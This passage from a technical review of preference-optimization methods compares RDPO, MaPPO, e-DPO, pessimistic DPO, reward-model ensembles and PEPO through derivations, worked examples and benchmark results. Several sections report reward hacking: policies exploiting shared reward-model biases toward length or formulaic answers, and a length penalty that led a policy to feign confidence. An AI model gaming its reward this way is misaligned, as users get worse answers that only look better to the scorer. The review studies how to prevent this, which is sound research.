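where R is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The exponential term comes from the labels and R² + V from the scores. At R = 5, the label term is about 3,700 and the score term is 25 + V. The labels would improve this bound only if the noise in the score gaps had a standard deviation of about 60 points. d-DPO has essentially the same guarantee without them.

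As with d-DPO, this guarantee would fail if the reward model were consistently biased, and a second source of evidence would then be valuable. RDPO's bound covers this case because E_score includes both systematic and random errors.

Missing scores raise the theoretical regret bound modestly. If only a fraction q of pairs have scores, the score term grows by a factor of 1/q, so losing half of the scores raises the bound by a factor of about 1.4.

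Both theorems also restrict the policy class so that the gap left to fit to the labels stays within the possible range of rewards. This restores the upper bound that RDPO's loss lacks. Viano and colleagues tried a penalty that enforces the restriction, which slightly improved results on two models and slightly worsened them on a third.

### How would a developer know the right setting?

The formula for β₁ needs E_score, which compares the scores with a true reward that nobody observes. It also needs E_label, whose theoretical value is far too loose to use. At R = 5 with 60,000 pairs, the leading factor R²e^(4R)/N is about 200,000, although the squared difference between two reward gaps in [−5, 5] can't exceed 100. Using this value in the formula would lead developers to trust almost any score.

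Viano and colleagues sensibly advise using a larger β/β₁ when the scores are more trusted. This advice is qualitative, so they tried five values of each parameter on Zephyr-7B and kept the best. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates in percent, with standard errors of 0.5 to 1.5 points. The starting model scored 15.1%.

| Method | Setting | Weight on the score gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDPO | β₁ = 1 | β/β₁ = 0.1 | 11.7 |
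| RDPO | β₁ = 0.1 | β/β₁ = 1 | 23.4 |
| RDPO | β₁ = 0.025 | β/β₁ = 4 | 17.8 |
| RDPO | β₁ = 0.01 | β/β₁ = 10 | 16.0 |
| RDPO | β₁ = 0.008 | β/β₁ = 12.5 | 15.2 |
| ML-RDPO | V = 1 | 1/(2V) = 0.5 | 2.4 |
| ML-RDPO | V = 0.1 | 1/(2V) = 5 | 17.7 |
| ML-RDPO | V = 0.02 | 1/(2V) = 25 | 19.1 |
| ML-RDPO | V = 0.01 | 1/(2V) = 50 | 23.5 |
| ML-RDPO | V = 0.005 | 1/(2V) = 100 | 19.6 |

RDPO is quite sensitive to β₁. Too much trust in the score gaps removes the gain, and too little leaves a method close to DPO, which here did worse than no training. ML-RDPO's failure at V = 1 is strange, because a score gap of 2 gives an optimal βh of 2.11 at V = 1 and 2.00 at V = 0.01. Targets this similar can't explain a 21-point drop, so training itself probably went wrong.

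The best setting doesn't carry over between model sizes either. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the best β₁ was 0.005, which puts 20 times as much weight on the same scores as the setting for Zephyr. The theory doesn't explain this, since the accuracy of a score doesn't depend on which model trains on it. Viano and colleagues suspect it has to do with optimization, which their analysis leaves out.

A developer with some independent human labels could check how often the scores predict those labels and whether a one-point gap corresponds to a 73% preference. This would catch useless or badly scaled scores, but the developer would still need to sweep over β₁ for each model, using a judge that doesn't share the scores' mistakes.

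### Results on UltraFeedback

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. The baselines were DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only labels; d-DPO, which uses only scores; and reward-aware preference optimization and MaPPO, which use both.

RDPO had the highest win rate on ArenaHard for all three models and came second or third on AlpacaEval. ML-RDPO was best on AlpacaEval for Mistral and Zephyr. Reward-aware preference optimization was best there for Llama but did less well elsewhere. When the judge compared the trained models with one another, RDPO did well against every baseline. ML-RDPO did even better on Mistral and Zephyr and slightly worse on Llama, where IPO and reward-aware preference optimization were also strong.

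Some of this advantage may come from tuning. Viano and colleagues chose β₁ and V using Zephyr's AlpacaEval results, so Zephyr's scores on that benchmark partly reflect this selection. The Llama and Mistral results are more trustworthy because they reused the same settings. Most baselines used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. d-DPO and IPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and IPO also used β = 0.8 and length normalization. For RDPO, β = β₁ = 0.1 gives an effective penalty of 0.05, so DPO at β = 0.05 would have been a closer match.

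ML-RDPO's lead over d-DPO is particularly hard to attribute to the labels. At V = 0.01 the two losses have nearly identical targets, but ML-RDPO used ten times d-DPO's learning rate.

UltraFeedback is also not well suited to testing the central idea, because its labels only repeat the sign of the score gap and so aren't an independent measurement. RDPO's theorem allows for this dependence, but ML-RDPO's derivation assumes there is none. The experiments can therefore show that using the size of the gap helps, but they provide little evidence about whether human labels and reward-model scores correct each other's errors.

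Viano and colleagues retuned the baselines for three smaller SmolLM2 models and compared each method at its best epoch. Reward-aware preference optimization and RIPO did best at 135 million parameters, and RDPO came third. The three were about equal at 360 million, and RDPO was clearly ahead at 1.7 billion. ML-RDPO was weaker at these sizes but always beat DPO and d-DPO.

### Corrupted and missing ratings

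To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the scores of the two responses in 0%, 10% or 30% of the pairs and left the labels unchanged. With Llama-3.1-8B and β₁ = 0.1, RDPO's performance barely changed. With β₁ = 0.025, it fell quickly as the number of swaps grew.

The loss explains part of this result. For a pair with a score gap of 2 and β₁ = 0.1, swapping the scores changes the offset from 2 to −2 and the initial slope from −0.88 to −0.12. The policy still moves toward the labelled winner, but more slowly. At β₁ = 0.025, the offset changes from 8 to −8 and the slope almost vanishes, so the pair contributes almost nothing to training. A wrong score never reverses the direction of RDPO's update, although it can in d-DPO. But losing 30% of the pairs shouldn't do great damage by itself, so the steep decline at β₁ = 0.025 remains partly unexplained.

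A second test added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the scores. The two settings performed similarly when the noise was small, but β₁ = 0.1 performed better when it was large. Tests on Mistral and Zephyr showed the same trend.

These results support the theory's claim that, however bad the scores are, some β₁ makes RDPO at least as good as DPO. This is almost true by construction, since a large enough β₁ turns RDPO into DPO. The tests were also fairly easy, because the labels still recorded which response originally had the higher score and the errors were random, whereas a reward model tends to make the same mistake on many similar pairs.

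In a third test, ML-RDPO on Mistral-7B still beat DPO when only half of the training pairs had scores. If V was again 0.01, the scored pairs would have dominated training, and the method may have amounted to d-DPO on half the data. Running d-DPO on the scored half alone would show whether the labels on the unscored pairs contributed anything.

### MaPPO: scaling the push on the loser

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, combine labels and scores in another way. They rescale the scores so that the gap Δr lies between 0 and 1, and multiply only the rejected response's log-ratio by it:

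```
L_MaPPO = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − Δr · β log[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )
```

At Δr = 1, this is DPO. As Δr approaches 0 (a near tie), the rejected response disappears from the loss and training only makes the preferred response more likely, much like imitation. This counters the drop in the preferred response's likelihood that DPO often causes.

Lan and colleagues present the method as Bayesian, with the score gap entering through a prior on the reward. They chose a prior that simplifies the loss and acknowledge that other forms would work. DPO relies on the partition function canceling, but it no longer cancels once the two log-ratios have different weights, so a term (1 − Δr) · β log Z(x) should remain. MaPPO omits this term, so its loss is better understood as a useful heuristic.

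One of their examples has two correct answers to an arithmetic question, scored 0.95 and 0.91. The table gives the log-probabilities of both answers before and after training.

| Answer | Before preference training | After DPO | After MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −14.3 | −121.5 | −10.4 |
| Rejected | −43.4 | −443.2 | −321.1 |
| Difference | 29.1 | 321.7 | 310.7 |

Unlike DPO, MaPPO keeps the preferred answer likely, but it separates two almost equally good answers by nearly as much. The preferred answer's log-probability can rise by at most 14.3 nats before its probability reaches 1, so the loss can keep falling only if the rejected answer becomes less likely.

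For the benchmark tests, Lan and colleagues sampled eight responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a public reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The table gives win rates in percent for the offline runs.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, MaPPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 30.6 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.5 | 28.4 | 22.4 | 29.5 |
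| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.0 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 46.3 | 51.7 | 81.4 | 87.1 |

MaPPO also did less damage to other abilities than DPO. DPO cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on grade-school math from 81.7 to 71.3, while MaPPO kept it at 80.1. This fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from keeping good responses likely. Training with the same weight below 1 on every rejected response would show how much the individual score gaps add.

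MaPPO's gains are larger than most of those reported for d-DPO or offsets, but they didn't carry over to the comparison by Viano and colleagues, where MaPPO never came first. The training pairs and the spread of the scores were different there. The rescaling acts as a hyperparameter, since halving every score gap halves the weight on every rejected response, although Lan and colleagues say that MaPPO adds none.

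## Training against several reward models at once

A reward model that overrates long answers inflates the target of every long answer in the dataset, and nothing in its own scores reveals the mistake. Several reward models provide a partial check, because they may disagree about the responses that one of them misjudges. Fisch and colleagues use such disagreement through pessimism. They collect a set S of plausible reward models and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

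```
maximize over π   min over r in S   of   E_π[ r(x, y) ] − E_π_ref[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

The first two terms give the policy's advantage, which is its average score minus the reference policy's. Without the subtraction, a reward model that scored everything ten points lower than the others would always be the worst case, even if it ranked responses exactly as they do.

The reference policy has an objective value of zero under every reward model, so the best policy's worst-case value is at least zero. The best policy's average reward is therefore at least as high as the reference policy's under every reward model in S. This average is over all prompts, so the best policy can still do badly on some of them.

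### Where the forward KL penalty comes from

Suppose first that S contains a single reward model r, whose best policy is π_r. As in DPO's derivation, r equals β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. Averaging this over each policy's responses to one prompt gives

```
E_π_r[ r ]   =  β · KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) + β log Z
E_π_ref[ r ] = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r) + β log Z
```

When we subtract the second line from the first, log Z cancels. The objective also deducts β · KL(π_r ‖ π_ref), which removes another term and leaves

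```
best achievable value under r = β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r)
```

With two equally likely responses, a reward gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.88. The policy's advantage is 0.076 and its KL penalty is 0.033, so its net value is 0.043. The forward KL divergence is 0.43 nats, and multiplying it by β also gives 0.043.

Fisch and colleagues then swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, which pairs each reward model with its own best policy, π_r. The worst case is then the reward model with the smallest β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). They prove that the pessimistic policy is the π_r with the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference.

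### Two opposite reward models

The set containing only r and −r shows that the swap needs a further condition. A policy's advantage under −r is the negative of its advantage under r, so its worst case is never above zero. Only the reference policy reaches zero, so it is the max-min solution. But the best policy for r favors one response and the best policy for −r favors the other, and neither equals the reference policy. Applying the theorem to the example above would give one of these two policies, whose worst-case value is −0.109.

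The proof in the paper's appendix justifies the swap on the grounds that the objective is linear in the reward. It omits the requirement that the set of reward models also be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result under the explicit condition that the set is compact and "convex-like". A compact convex set meets this condition, but a short list of trained networks does not.

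In theory, adding every weighted average of the reward models to S fixes this. An average never gives a policy a lower advantage than the worst of the models does, so the max-min problem is unchanged. The enlarged set is convex, which makes the swap valid. The correct answer is therefore the best policy for one of these averages, the one whose best policy is closest to the reference. For r and −r, equal weights give a reward of zero everywhere, so the best policy for that average is the reference policy.

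The error matters most when reward models disagree about which response is better. For a single prompt with two equally likely responses, score gaps of 3 and 1 lead to the policy for a gap of 1, with or without averages. With gaps of 3 and −1, the original theorem selects the policy for a gap of −1, but the correct choice is to keep the reference policy unchanged.

### The loss follows the closest reward model

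For training, Fisch and colleagues relax the requirement that the policy be optimal for some member of S. The policy may miss that target, but it pays for the squared error:

```
L = min over r in S of E[ ( Δr − βh )² ] + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)
```

This is the e-DPO loss, where γ sets the strength of the forward KL penalty. The minimum is over distillation errors, so the policy moves toward the reward model it already matches best rather than toward the lowest score.

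Suppose four reward models score y_1 at 3, a fifth scores it at −1, and all five score y_2 at 1.5. The score gaps are 1.5 for the four models and −2.5 for the fifth. At the start of training h is 0, so the squared errors are 2.25 and 6.25. Ignoring the small penalty, with β = 0.1 the policy moves to h = 15, which matches the four models' gap, and the fifth model's low score for y_1 has no effect. If the policy had started below h = −5, it would have been closer to the fifth model's gap and would have moved to h = −25.

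Because training starts at the reference policy, the loss initially favors the reward model with the smallest score gaps. This is cautious if small gaps reflect real uncertainty, but the loss also favors a reward model whose gaps are small only because its scores are on a narrower scale.

The implementation takes the minimum separately for each batch of 16 examples, so the policy can follow different reward models on different batches. In effect, this adds to S reward models that combine existing members, with different members used for different batches.

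The penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is easy to compute. It is the average of log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x) over responses drawn from the reference policy. Only the second term depends on π, so minimizing the penalty amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those responses. The penalty is large when π assigns very low probability to a response that the reference policy often produces.

This addresses the gap in d-DPO's protection, which still lets both responses in a pair become unlikely together. If the policy has a free parameter for every response, minimizing the forward KL divergence for a given h leaves all responses outside the pair at their reference probabilities. The pair's combined probability therefore stays the same, and only the split between its two responses changes.

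The forward KL penalty also helps the bag-of-words policy. Many settings of the policy's parameters give "the cat sat" the target lead of 6 nats over "the dog sat". Plain d-DPO stops at one where "cat cat cat" has a probability of 0.75 and "the cat sat" has 0.002. Of the settings that meet the target, the one with the smallest forward KL divergence gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and leaves "the" and "sat" at 0.25 each. "The cat sat" then has a probability of 0.031, twice its starting value, and "cat cat cat" has 0.12. Even a weak penalty leads toward this solution, given enough training. In experiments by Fisch and colleagues, the penalty made the likelihood of both training responses fall less, although it was computed on other responses.

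### One reward model with the penalty is already pessimistic

With one reward model, the loss is d-DPO's squared error plus the penalty. Fisch and colleagues show that the policy minimizing this sum also has the smallest forward KL divergence among all policies whose squared error is at most some λ. If another policy had a smaller divergence and no larger error, its sum would be lower, so the first policy would not be the minimizer.

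Every policy is optimal for some reward, so limiting the policy's error also limits which rewards count as plausible. S therefore consists of all rewards whose gaps match the reward model's to within a mean squared error of λ. This set is convex, so the swap is justified here. The pessimistic interpretation is therefore better justified with one reward model than with a list of several.

The developer chooses γ, and λ follows from it. With two equally likely responses, a score gap of 2 and β = 0.1, the optimal h is about 20 − 25γ. Fisch and colleagues raised γ from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, and later found that a constant value worked about as well. At γ = 0.01, the penalty lowers h for this pair only from 20 to 19.75, which is equivalent to reducing the score gap by 0.025. The penalty has a larger effect on everything the squared error leaves undetermined.

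### Pessimistic DPO

The same penalty can be added to DPO, without any reward model:

```
L_p-DPO = −log σ(βh) + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)
```

The plausible rewards are now those that fit the labels almost as well as possible. This set includes finite rewards, because raising a reward gap from 6 to infinity lowers the DPO loss by only 0.0025. The penalty favors these finite rewards. In the two-response example, p-DPO stops at h ≈ 29 when γ = 0.01 and at h ≈ 76 when γ = 0.0001.

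Fisch and colleagues also analyze a version that computes the penalty on the responses in the dataset, and find that the best h depends only on β and the penalty's weight, so every pair has the same target, as in IPO. But the loss is flatter than IPO's far from that target, so conflicting targets distort its solution less. In a small numerical test with three responses, adding the label that y_3 beats y_1 barely changed p-DPO's solution but shrank IPO's gaps.

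Liu and colleagues derived a closely related objective by a different argument. They let an adversary choose any reward, rather than one from a fixed set of reward models, but penalize rewards that fit the preference labels badly. After the same kind of swap, the objective becomes the DPO loss plus an imitation loss on responses from a baseline policy. If the baseline is the reference policy, this is p-DPO. They recommend a baseline that the data cover well, and in their experiments they use the preferred responses for the imitation loss.

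In their three-response example, the reference policy gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only label prefers *a* to *b*. DPO drives the probability of *b* to zero but does not constrain *c*, so it allows a solution in which *a* and *c* each have probability 0.5. Imitating the preferred response moves all the probability to *a*. With a small γ, p-DPO raises *a* to nearly 0.9 and leaves *c* at 0.1, because no label involves *c*. Both results improve on DPO's, and the argument also gives a theoretical reason for the supervised loss that NVIDIA added to DPO for Nemotron-4 340B.

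### Choosing the set

If S is too small, it may contain no reward model close to what people want, in which case doing well under every member guarantees little. If S is too large, almost any change to the policy will score worse under some member, so the policy will stay close to the reference. Adding a reward model cannot raise the best worst-case value, and a single model that is contrary enough, such as −r, can reduce it to zero.

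Fisch and colleagues recommend using the smallest set of reward models that contains a reasonable approximation to the true reward. Verifying this requires knowing the true reward, so in practice people choose the set by guessing which mistakes are likely. Fisch and colleagues expected errors related to length, so they trained their reward models on data subsets with deliberately different length biases. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model gave no benefit.

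### Combining scores before distillation

Developers can also merge the scores of several reward models into one score per response and then run ordinary d-DPO. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares merging by the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. It uses the merged scores for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The d-DPO theorem holds for any finite reward, so the same merging formulas can supply offline targets.

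The table applies them to the five reward models from the earlier example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The last two rows show e-DPO with a negligible penalty and the exact max-min answer, assuming these are the only two responses and the reference policy assigns them equal probability.

| Rule | Score for y_1 | Score for y_2 | Target for βh | Target for h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 7 |
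| Minimum | −1 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −25 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.92 | 1.5 | −0.58 | −5.8 |
| Closest reward model | – | – | 1.5 | 15 |
| Exact max-min | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The rules disagree even about which response should become more likely. The minimum is harsher than the max-min objective because it uses the worst reward model for each response separately, while max-min uses one worst model for the whole policy. The mean weights the reward models equally, while max-min uses the weights that keep the policy closest to the reference.

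Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, which also judged the results. They combined the five models' scores using the mean, the minimum, or a variance penalty. With best-of-n sampling, all three rules improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30%, or up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, the gold score eventually declined when the mean was used, but not when the minimum or the variance penalty was used. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented such a decline only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

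In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out a problem with taking the minimum of scores. Bradley-Terry training allows all of a reward model's scores for a prompt to shift by the same constant, which can differ between models. If the fifth model in the example scored both responses 5 points higher, its preferences would be the same, but the minimum for y_1 would rise from −1 to 3, changing the merged gap from −2.5 to 1.5. To address this, they add a small penalty to reward-model training that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero.

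Taking the minimum of the score gaps doesn't solve the problem, because the target would depend on which response came first. The smallest gap for y_1 over y_2 is −2.5, but the smallest gap for y_2 over y_1 is −1.5, which implies that y_1 is better by 1.5. e-DPO avoids both difficulties because it compares the policy with each reward model's gaps separately.

### Errors that every reward model shares

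No merging rule can detect a mistake that all the reward models make. If all five overrate a wordy answer, the minimum score is also too high and the variance between scores is small.

To study how much reward models differ, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into a reward model five times. The 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when used to pick the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run were more alike and tended to overrate the same responses.

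Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single reward models. Varying the pretraining seed costs far more, since few developers can afford to pretrain a model five times. Even these ensembles failed to prevent some forms of reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too wordy when it was general quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats.

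The results from Coste and colleagues look more favorable to ensembles, although their five reward models shared one pretrained base. Their labels came from another model, with some flipped at random, and an ensemble averages out random errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for dialogue and Reddit summaries, and a bias toward length in such data can affect every reward model trained on it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) repeats their conclusion in its review of the field that ensembles improve robustness but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit.

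### A distribution of rewards for each response

A reward model can also represent uncertainty by outputting a distribution over rewards instead of a single number. For example, a Bayesian layer at the end of the network gives a mean μ and a variance σ² without running several models.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single pessimistic reward from such a distribution. They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution p with a worse one, Q, at a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p). The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and renormalizes, which leaves an effective reward of

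```
r̃(x, y) = −β log E_p[ exp( −r/β ) ]
```

As β grows, the penalty for changing the distribution dominates and r̃ approaches the mean. As β shrinks to zero, r̃ approaches the lowest possible reward. If p is Gaussian, r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). The formula thus contains all three rules that Coste and colleagues tested, and it suggests λ = 1/(2β) for the variance penalty.

At β = 0.1, a common value in DPO, that suggestion gives λ = 5, ten times the value that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n sampling. For y_1 in the running example, the exact formula gives −0.84, while the Gaussian version gives −13.8, far below the lowest score of −1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian version can be too pessimistic at small β, but still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, which have too few scores to show the shape of the distribution. With five reward models,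 even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

The value of λ is also a choice. One β controls how far the policy moves from the reference and the other controls the adversary, and Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity. Pessimism is a choice as well. A Bayesian calculation that averages exp(r/β) over the uncertainty gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the reward. This optimistic version gives 2.98 for y_1. The paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence about which version trains better policies.

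### PEPO: sampling where several policies agree

Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO) applies the minimum to policies instead of reward models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the preference pairs into L separate parts and train one policy on each. The loss is −log σ(βh + λ), which is DPO with an offset of the opposite sign to ODPO's. The combined policy is

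```
π_out(y|x) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x)
```

up to a correction that puts the policies' implicit rewards for each prompt on a common baseline. This is the best policy for the lowest of the implicit rewards, since π_ref cancels when we convert that reward back into a policy.

Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after rescaling. The middle response ends up most likely because both policies give it 0.3, while each of the others gets only 0.1 from one policy. PEPO also passes the test with r and −r. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the two trained policies give them probabilities of (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88), the minimums are equal and PEPO returns the reference policy.

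The guarantee compares PEPO with any other policy π*. With high probability, the shortfall in KL-regularized reward is at most about

```
√( C* · e^R · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N )
```

where R is the largest reward, |X| and |A| are the numbers of possible prompts and responses, N is the number of pairs and δ is the probability of failure. C* is the average over prompts of the sum of π*(y|x)²/π_data(y|x), where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. If π* always gives an answer that makes up 20% of the data, C* is 5. Known bounds for DPO use the worst such value over every policy, so one response with a probability of 0.001 raises the coefficient to at least 1,000, even if no good policy would use that response.

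Liu and colleagues give a similar guarantee that also applies beyond finite tables of responses, but it requires a known baseline policy that the data cover. PEPO does not require the baseline policy to be known, which helps with datasets like UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including proprietary ones.

However, the theorem's bound is useless for a language model because it depends on |A|², and the number of possible texts is so large. The theorem also requires L, the number of policies, to be at least 3.5 · log(|X||A|²/δ). For one prompt with 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure, that is 32 policies, while Barla and colleagues use two to four. Their analysis shows that, for a given pair, the chance that every policy overestimates the preference is at most e^(−2L/7), which is still 42% with three policies.

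The offset also differs between the theory and the experiments. In the theory, it lowers each observed win rate as if the response had lost two more comparisons, so a response that won its only comparison is treated as having a win rate of one third. The experiments use a constant λ of 0.1, which leaves each policy's best h infinite, as in DPO. The pessimism in the experiments therefore comes almost entirely from the minimum.

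Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped. PEPO's win rate rose and leveled off with three policies for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Larger ensembles did worse on the 7-billion-parameter models because each policy saw less data. The table shows each method's win rate, in percent, at its best epoch.

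| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

χ²PO is a DPO variant with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy, and the last column is a version of the method from Liu and colleagues. PEPO's lead is well outside the standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points, but each result comes from one training seed.

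PEPO's main drawback is slow text generation. Exact sampling draws a full response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies gives that response, divided by the sampled policy's own probability. In the three-response example, this accepts half of the draws. With language models, acceptance fell toward zero as training continued, and generating and judging answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU. Barla and colleagues therefore used a token-level version for the results above. It takes the lowest probability the policies give each possible next token and rescales these values to sum to one. This is even more pessimistic, but it never rejects a response, and the same evaluation took about 1.25 hours.

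Another version of PEPO accepts responses according to the mean probability minus η times the standard deviation. The guarantee requires η = √(L − 1) for L policies, or 1.4 for three, but η = 0.1 worked better. With that setting, PEPO needed about 1.2 attempts per answer and had a higher win rate than the token-level version in a test on the Llama model. Since η = 0.1 is close to averaging the policies, some of PEPO's gain may come from combining several models, regardless of pessimism. A comparison with a plain average would settle this.

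Training takes comparatively few resources because the policies share one frozen base model and differ only in small adapters, each adding about 0.5% to 1.5% to the parameters. Training four policies in parallel on four GPUs cut the time per epoch from 3.6 hours to 0.9. But the shared base limits how different the policies can be, and splitting the data doesn't remove a bias that runs through all of it. If annotators consistently favor long answers, every part of the dataset will reflect that preference and all the policies will learn it.

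e-DPO pays for its extra reward models once, when it scores the data, and produces an ordinary model. PEPO must run every policy for each token it generates, and it produces no single checkpoint for further training, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step of a training pipeline.

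## What robustness has been measured

To measure how well a method copes with bad preference data, researchers need to know the correct preferences. For summaries of Reddit posts, Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and relabeled every pair with it. They later used the same oracle to score the summaries that each trained policy wrote. The oracle inherited a bias toward longer summaries from its human data, and the longer summary is the preferred one in 61% of the relabeled pairs.

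They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won in a set share of pairs, from 20% to 80%. Every label still agrees with the oracle, so the bias comes only from which pairs were selected. At 20%, a model can get most pairs right by favoring short summaries, a rule that fails on new posts. Random errors, such as flipped labels or swapped ratings, partly cancel out over many pairs, but a correlation like this consistently pushes the policy in one direction.

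### Where each method wins

The experiment compared DPO and IPO with four of the methods based on distillation or pessimism: d-DPO with one reward model, the same loss with the forward KL penalty (dp-DPO), DPO with that penalty but no reward model (p-DPO), and e-DPO with five reward models. All policies and reward models started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The policies trained for 10,000 steps, just over five passes through the data. Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to choose the checkpoint and β, so a late collapse would not have hurt DPO's results.

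Every method improved on the starting model at every level of bias. When the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer, d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO all beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and e-DPO usually scored highest. When it was preferred in more than 60%, d-DPO scored highest, again significantly above DPO and IPO. In that range, the training data is biased toward longer summaries and the oracle also scores them higher, so a method that follows the data closely gets a higher score whether or not its summaries are better.

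p-DPO showed no advantage over the distilled methods, so the regression onto scores seems to matter more than the pessimistic penalty. Pessimism may also have a cost later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more conservative offline training can increase reward hacking once a reasoning model goes on to train online.

The best β for the DPO-style methods was larger when fewer long summaries won, so training on the most misleading data required the strongest regularization toward the reference policy. A developer whose validation data had the same bias as the training data might not discover that a larger β was needed.

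### Why the ensemble helped

The five reward models were trained on subsets of the same 30,000 pairs, chosen so that the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. Subsampling changes how much weight each kind of pair gets but adds no information. In the training set where longer summaries won only 20% of the pairs, they won 6,000, so a subset in which they win 80% can contain at most 7,500 pairs. A reward model trained on that subset learns a length bias opposite to that of the full set.

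Fisch and colleagues tracked which reward model came closest to the e-DPO policy on each training pair. When most of the preferred responses were short, the closest model was usually one trained on pairs with long preferred responses, and the reverse held when most were long.

This pattern probably comes from e-DPO's initial pull toward the reward model with the smallest score gaps. Suppose a short summary has better content than a long one, worth a score gap of 1, and each reward model's length bias adds or subtracts 0.8. A reward model that favors short summaries gives a gap of 1.8 and one that favors long summaries gives 0.2, so the policy initially moves toward 0.2.

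This process does not identify which bias is wrong. When most winners are long, the same rule leads the policy toward reward models that favor short summaries, contrary to the oracle's preferences. That would explain why e-DPO loses its lead to d-DPO when more than 60% of winners are long.

It would also explain why an ensemble of checkpoints from one training run gave no gain. The checkpoints were all trained on the same pairs, so they would share any length bias in them.

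### When the designers know the bias

Fisch and colleagues put the length bias into the data and then built an ensemble whose members differed along that dimension. A developer who knew about the bias could also balance the pairs by length and then either train a single reward model or run DPO on the balanced set. The experiment includes neither baseline, so it shows that the ensemble can correct a known bias but not that it does so better than simpler methods. It gives even less reason to expect the ensemble to protect against a bias that nobody suspected.

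Fisch and colleagues added no bias to Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, and the results there suggest that little of the advantage over DPO remains in ordinary use. Against the starting model, e-DPO won 65.8% of comparisons, d-DPO won 65.6% and DPO won 64.2%, so e-DPO's four extra reward models added almost nothing. When e-DPO was compared directly with DPO, e-DPO won 49.7%, DPO won 46.9% and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, e-DPO won 51.4%, and distinguishing that from an even split with 95% confidence would take roughly 4,600 comparisons.

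Correcting a known bias can also create a new one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalized length while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with online reinforcement learning. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty. Length and confidence are correlated in the reward model's scores, so when length was penalized, the policy sought high scores by expressing more confidence instead.

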